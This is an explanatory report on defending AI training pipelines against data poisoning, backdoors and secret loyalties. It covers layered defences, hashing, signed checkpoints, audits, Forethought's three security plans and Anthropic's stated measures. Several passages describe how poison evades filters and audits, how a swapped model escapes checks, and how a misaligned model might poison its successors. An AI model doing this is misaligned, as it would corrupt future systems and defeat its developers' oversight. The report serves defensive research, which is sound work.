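Recurring delays slow progress more. Anthropic also plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. That could give auditors time to look for a hidden loyalty before the model helps to build its successor. Lifland's group estimates that keeping this rule throughout a period of rapid AI progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model of AI progress to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. They explain that the delays aren't longer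 because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly less capable.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic has given up. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim.

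Investors didn't obviously object, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after they first went on sale to the public. The rise may have had other causes, and it is little evidence of whether customers will wait. Rojas points out that business customers rely on predictable releases and that OpenAI and Google have kept updating their models frequently.

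## What would defence in depth for a training pipeline involve?

No defence described so far stops every attack, so a developer has to combine several, which security engineers call defence in depth. An attack that gets past one layer may still fail at another, but the layers help less if they miss the same attacks.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a developer has three layers, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, the share of attacks that passes all three is

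0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

Now suppose that an attack that passes one layer has an even chance of passing each of the next, because whatever hid it from the first tends to hide it from the others too. The share is then

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%,

which is 25 times as high. If all three layers miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get through and the second and third layers add nothing.

Layers of defence that all look for suspicious text are likely to miss the same poisoned examples. In experiments by Draganov and colleagues, innocent-looking answers got past both word filters and language-model judges, so a developer who used both would have gained almost nothing from the second.

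A developer should therefore choose layers that fail for different reasons, even if some are weaker. Suppose the first filter misses 10% of attacks. A second filter of similar design also misses 10% of all attacks, but it misses half of those that got past the first, so the two together let through 5%. Replacing the second filter with a cruder check that misses 30% of attacks, for reasons unrelated to the first filter's misses, would reduce the total to 3%.

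These calculations assume that attacks arrive at random. An attacker who has a copy of the first filter can keep rewriting the poisoned data until it passes, so the first layer stops nothing. The other two layers then let through 1% of attacks if their misses are independent, and 25% if each gives an attack an even chance of getting through.

### Who can change what

Banerjee and Aarne sort defences into four approaches: securing the infrastructure, auditing the data, auditing the model, and controlling the model once it is in use. Infrastructure comes first because it determines who can alter everything else. They recommend that several people approve every dataset change, filter update and new model release.

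If each of the eight engineers who maintain the data filters at the invented company has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being hostile, the chance that at least one is hostile is about 0.8%. The chance that two are hostile, and could approve each other's changes, is only about 0.003%. But a hostile engineer may not need an accomplice, because an honest colleague could approve a harmful change by mistake. If honest reviewers miss 30% of harmful changes, the risk that one is approved is about 0.24%, nearly all of it from careless reviews. The calculation also assumes that each engineer's chance of being hostile is independent of the others', whereas an intelligence service might recruit two.

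Two-person approval doesn't stop poison that arrives in a web page, because the people who approve the dataset haven't read it. According to Banerjee and Aarne, known engineering practice is enough against ordinary attackers, but defending against the most capable states involves unsolved research problems.

### Storage and hashes

The company can keep each dataset it has approved on write-once storage, which lets people read files but not alter them. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend keeping copies in different places and regularly recomputing their hashes.

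The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from US, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, recommends that whoever revises a dataset sign the new version cryptographically. It also recommends that the developer check the database's certificate at the start of each training run and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database.

Hashes supplied by a dataset's publisher also defeat one of the cheapest known attacks, in which an attacker buys expired web addresses that the dataset still lists. According to the guidance, poisoning a dataset this way costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some.

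Hashing is mature and takes little compute. However, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, supply-chain guidance that agencies from eight countries issued in March 2026, points out that hashing doesn't detect changes made before publication.

### Provenance records

Provenance records extend this protection to the history of the data. Banerjee and Aarne propose storing a stable address and collection time for each web page, and logging every filter and edit so that investigators can tell whether a later processing step introduced the poison. The NSA guidance recommends a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite, so that no one acting alone can secretly alter the history.

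Good records let the company act on a suspicion, for example by removing one contractor's answers or finding every page that a faulty rewriting tool changed. They don't prevent poisoning, and they help much less with a web page whose author is unknown.

This layer is less mature than hashing. NCSC-NZ says methods that show every change since a dataset's creation are still being developed, and Banerjee and Aarne call for research on how outside suppliers could prove that nobody has tampered with their data. Sharif has drafted an internet specification for signed records of training data, model weights and deployments, but it is an individual proposal and has not been adopted as a standard.

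### Filters, and samples to test them

NCSC-NZ recommends holding outside data on isolated machines until it passes automated tests. The filters in those tests can catch familiar or crude poison, but they often miss poisoned examples that look normal, and an insider may have weakened them.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest detecting such tampering by planting known poisoned samples that a working filter should catch. The company has to keep a separate record of these samples and remove any that get through, or it will poison its own model.

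Planting samples is a better way to find a broken filter than to confirm that one works. Suppose the company plants 100 and the filter catches them all. A filter that misses 3% would still pass this test about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). To be equally confident that the filter misses no more than one in a thousand, the company would have to plant about 3,000 and catch them all. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of poison it had planted.

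A check that ignores content could complement these filters. The NSA guidance suggests accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so an attacker would have to control many sites. This rule might catch poison that reads well. But a propaganda network with enough sites could satisfy it, and if the rule were applied to text, it would discard facts that only a few pages mention.

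### Signed checkpoints

Google (2025) argues for signing models because nobody can tell from inspecting the weights whether an attacker has changed them. The Open Source Security Foundation published a specification for this in June 2025, and OpenSSF (2025) credits contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and other companies. NVIDIA explains that the signer lists the hash of every file in the model and puts one signature over the whole bundle, so replacing a single file invalidates the signature. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a program that signs or verifies a model with one command.

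A valid signature shows who approved a model and that nobody has changed it since, but the model may already have contained a backdoor when the developer signed it.

During training, the company can sign each checkpoint as it saves the weights and refuse to resume from one that fails verification. This catches a checkpoint swapped in storage, but not a change made by someone who controls the computers updating the weights. Repeated training runs don't currently produce identical weights, but Banerjee and Aarne see promise in making training exactly repeatable. An auditor could then start from one checkpoint, replay the recorded data and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

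Such replays would also take a lot of computing power. If the company saves the model after every thousandth of its 1.1 million updates, it has about 1,100 intervals to check, and replaying them all would double the computation needed for training. Replaying a random 11 would add only 1%, but would have just a 1% chance of catching a single swap. The company would have a better chance if it also replayed any interval in which the model's performance changed unexpectedly.

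*Data center security standards for AI*, from the US think tank FAI, finds that existing standards don't sufficiently cover the integrity of checkpoints or access to them.

### Audits at several stages

Banerjee and Aarne recommend running automated black-box and white-box tests at every checkpoint and storing the results in a signed record with the training settings and data sources. An audit of the finished model alone may reveal a backdoor without showing where it came from.

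If a company finds a backdoor in a finished model, it can use saved checkpoints to trace when the backdoor appeared. It first tests the checkpoint from halfway through training. If that checkpoint doesn't have the backdoor, the backdoor appeared later, so the company next tests the checkpoint from three-quarters of the way through. By continuing to halve the range, it can find the right interval among 1,100 checkpoint intervals in about 11 tests. That interval contains 10 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the training data.

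This search would work best for a swapped checkpoint or a batch of poison that an insider added all at once. Poison from the web is normally scattered throughout training, so most of it would lie outside the interval in which the backdoor became noticeable. The company could then search all its records for the trigger or the bad behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne consider this easier than general filtering, because there may be few kinds of catastrophic behaviour to look for. Poison like that of Draganov and colleagues would still be hard to find, since even an informed judge missed most of it.

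All of this depends on an audit finding something. Lamerton and Roger's auditors never uncovered a narrow loyalty without knowing the politician's name, and asking the same questions at more checkpoints would probably not have helped.

### Incident response and retraining

NCSC-NZ recommends that organisations maintain an incident response plan for their AI supply chain. For a poisoned model, the plan could have these steps:

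1. Stop training and any release that depends on the suspect model.
2. Preserve the data, logs and checkpoints so that nobody can destroy evidence.
3. Use the provenance records to find everything the suspect source contributed.
4. Return to a checkpoint from before the poison entered, remove the poison and train again.
5. Test the new model for the behaviour that exposed the old one, and check any other models that learned from the old one's outputs.

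The cost of retraining depends mostly on where the poison entered. If it was in the contractors' answers, the company can keep the pretrained model and repeat post-training. If it was in the web crawl, the company may have to restart pretraining, which Banerjee and Aarne say would be "financially catastrophic".

FAI notes that the value of lost computing time complicates decisions about containment and recovery. Managers will therefore be tempted to continue a suspect run. The company should decide in advance who can stop a run and on what evidence, as the NSA guidance does with its rule about failed certificates. If doubts remain after retraining, the company can restrict what the deployed model can do and monitor its actions.

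### Which layers does each attack meet?

A pipeline with all these layers may still have only one or two between a particular attacker and the model.

| Attack | Layers that could stop or reveal it | Layers that don't help |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web page | Filters, audits | Two-person approval, hashes, signed checkpoints |
| Contractor's poisoned answers | Filters, provenance records, audits | Hashes, signed checkpoints |
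| Poison an employee adds to stored data | Two-person approval, hashes, provenance records, audits | Filters, if the data have already passed them |
| Weakened filter | Two-person approval, planted samples | Hashes of the training data, signed checkpoints |
| Swapped checkpoint | Two-person approval, signatures, later audits | Filters, provenance records |

The most mature layers, such as access controls and signatures, mainly protect against insiders and intruders. Strengthening them won't stop someone who posts poisoned data on the web, because that attacker has to get past only filters and audits, the two layers with the weakest experimental results.

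Banerjee and Aarne judge all four of their approaches "significantly underdeveloped", and consider the control of deployed models the least developed. They say the infrastructure work is difficult engineering that could slow development, and that well-hidden poison is hard to find by auditing data and models.

### Forethought's three plans

Forethought instead divides the problem by how much security the developer already has. Its January 2026 research note, which it describes as rough, concerns attackers who want to give a powerful AI a secret loyalty or a password that turns off its safeguards. Forethought thinks the danger could be catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research, because a disloyal model could then help build its successors and pass the loyalty on.

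| | Audits of the trained model | No secret swaps of the model or its instructions | Tamper-proof record of all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan C | Yes | No | No |

Under Plan C, an attacker can train a disloyal model separately and substitute it for the one that passed the audit, without poisoning anything. Better auditing methods can't prevent this, because nobody audits the replacement.

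Plan B closes that route, so the disloyal model has to pass the audits itself. But the attacker can still add training data that the company doesn't know about. Auditors then have to find a secret password, or a loyalty that rarely affects the model's behaviour, by examining only the finished model.

Plan A gives the defenders the data as well. The attacker's examples must get past the filters, and they then stay on record, so auditors can re-examine them whenever the model behaves oddly or someone invents a better detector. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, reading a sample of the data exposed poison that audits of the model missed when the auditors didn't have the politician's name.

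Forethought thinks this gives defenders a strong advantage. That seems right for poison that a reader can recognise. It seems less certain for innocent-looking poison such as Phantom Transfer's, because a complete record lets defenders inspect the data but doesn't make it easier to interpret.

In January, Forethought suspected that leading companies were at Plan C. It thinks Plan A will probably be in place by the time these attacks could be catastrophic, because AI will have sped up the engineering. But if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, companies may only have reached Plan B. Forethought would therefore put about 55% of additional research effort into Plan B, 40% into Plan A and 5% into Plan C.

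The note also says that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in current models. Four months later, Lamerton and Roger's audits failed to catch one. The loyalty in their study appeared only in conversations with extremists, so Forethought may still be right that audits could catch a loyalty that influences everything a model does.

### Testing the plans with attackers

Forethought proposes contests between an attacking team and a defending team. For Plan A, a contest would work as follows:

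1. The defenders set up good current filters and audits, then stop changing them.
2. The attackers try to train in harmful behaviour that the defenders don't detect and that appears when people use the model.
3. If the attackers fail, they get more help, such as the chance to add large amounts of data at any time, practise against the defences or inspect the half-trained model.
4. When an attack succeeds, the attackers stop changing it and the defenders look for an answer.
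5. If the defenders can't find a reliable one, they get an additional security measure, such as keeping the filter's design secret.

The contest would show which attacks work and which security measures the defenders need. In a Plan B contest, the defenders might also move last, for example by trying a version of the dummy-backdoor defence with ten passwords of their own.

Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to run similar exercises with two kinds of team. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the company's systems, while specialist firms would start with some access and try to corrupt a model. Banerjee and Aarne cite a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used only publicly available tools to expose serious weaknesses in military networks and other critical infrastructure.

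The specialist firms would attack a copy of the pipeline, since damaging a real training run could waste millions of dollars in computing time. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure whether a copy would be realistic enough. They also don't know how to test poison added during pretraining, because the poison has to survive every later stage of training.

### What official guidance asks for

The NSA guidance lists ten practices, including provenance records, hashes, signatures, access controls and regular risk assessments. It recommends signing the data used for fine-tuning and for learning from human feedback. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that use AI, such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, although parts are meant for companies that build large models.

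It is much less specific about how to find poisoned data. The agencies say it is impractical to prescribe exact methods for filtering web-scale data and call this a "best-effort endeavor". They advise organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data to avoid using it until better ways of establishing trust exist.

Two pieces of their advice offer little protection against backdoors, though they make more sense against general damage. One is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison, which barely hindered the simple backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested later that year. The other is to treat sudden changes in a model's performance as a likely sign of an attack, and gradual changes as a sign that the world has changed since training. A backdoor may not change performance until somebody uses the trigger.

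The 2026 supply-chain guidance adds a register of approved model versions and an "AI bill of materials", a list of a system's components and data sources. NCSC-NZ also says the 2025 guidance confirmed that attackers are already poisoning training data. The 2025 guidance explains how such attacks work and what they cost, but does not name any incident.

Detailed US standards for developers are still to come. NIST (2026) planned a volume on security controls for AI developers and expected to finish the whole series in 2027 if resources allowed. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's page, still listed these controls as a proposed use case. The only draft guidance it offered was a January outline about a different kind of system. (The project's name changed that month because an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence"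 instead of "artificial intelligence".)

Banerjee and Aarne want NIST standards to define three levels of protection. The first would withstand about ten experienced attackers with up to $1 million, and the second about 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million. The third would withstand 1,000 people working for several years with close to $1 billion. A developer could then say which attackers its layers of defence are meant to stop.

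### What Anthropic says it does

Anthropic's published plans resemble parts of Forethought's. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on 19 October 2026, describes a prototype that checks whether a deployed model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. Plan B requires this sort of protection against swaps. While building the prototype, Anthropic began signing all the tokens that pass between its internal systems, which exposed one rare and harmless error.

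By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. This is partly to make sure nobody has manipulated its training. It would bring the company closer to Plan A, but the roadmap doesn't include a tamper-proof record of every training example.

Anthropic thinks its systems could fully automate the work of large teams of top researchers, in fields including AI, as early as the beginning of 2027. Forethought's reasoning implies that a secret loyalty becomes most dangerous at that point. If both are right, the records would be ready just in time, and any delay would mean facing that danger without them.

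In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considers whether a misaligned model might poison the training data of its successors. The company's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, has sections on monitoring training data and on using simulated attacks to test the monitoring of reinforcement learning. Anthropic doesn't present its audits as a complete answer, and NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company as expecting backdoors from deliberate poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch".

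The roadmap also reports that Anthropic dropped one layer, a routine check of a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards against the written principles for its Claude models. Anthropic dropped it because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A recent repeat also flagged nothing. The check may have been redundant, or there may have been nothing to find. Planted samples could help distinguish these explanations, but the roadmap doesn't say whether Anthropic used any.

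### Do more layers create false confidence?

Extra layers slow work down, and extra filters also discard clean data. Suppose three filters each miss 10% of poison and wrongly remove 5% of clean examples, all independently. If the company deletes whatever any filter flags, only 0.1% of the poison gets through, but it loses 14% of its clean data. If it deletes only what at least two filters flag, it loses 0.7% of its clean data and lets through 2.8% of the poison. Filters that fail for different reasons catch more poison together, but their false alarms also overlap less, so together they flag more clean data.

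False confidence may be more harmful. A company that assumes its three layers are independent will believe that one attack in 1,000 gets through, when the true figure could be one in 40. It may then release a model it would otherwise have held back. Layers can also create new weaknesses, because each security tool is more software that an attacker might compromise. NCSC-NZ warns that it can be hard to verify how well AI security tools work.

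Even a careful risk assessment can miss an entire route of attack. Anthropic's first risk report, published in February 2026, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company later raised its rating of the risk its models posed that month from "very low" to "low". In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. Neither case involved poisoning, but contractors with access to a company's models may also supply its training data.

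These are good reasons to test layers and to avoid multiplying their advertised success rates, but weaker reasons to do without layers. Hashes and signatures discard no clean data and block some attacks almost completely, whether or not the filters work. The company can measure how much its layers overlap by sending the same planted attacks through all of them and counting how many pass each combination. If a second filter catches nothing that the first one missed, the company can drop it and spend the money on a different kind of check.
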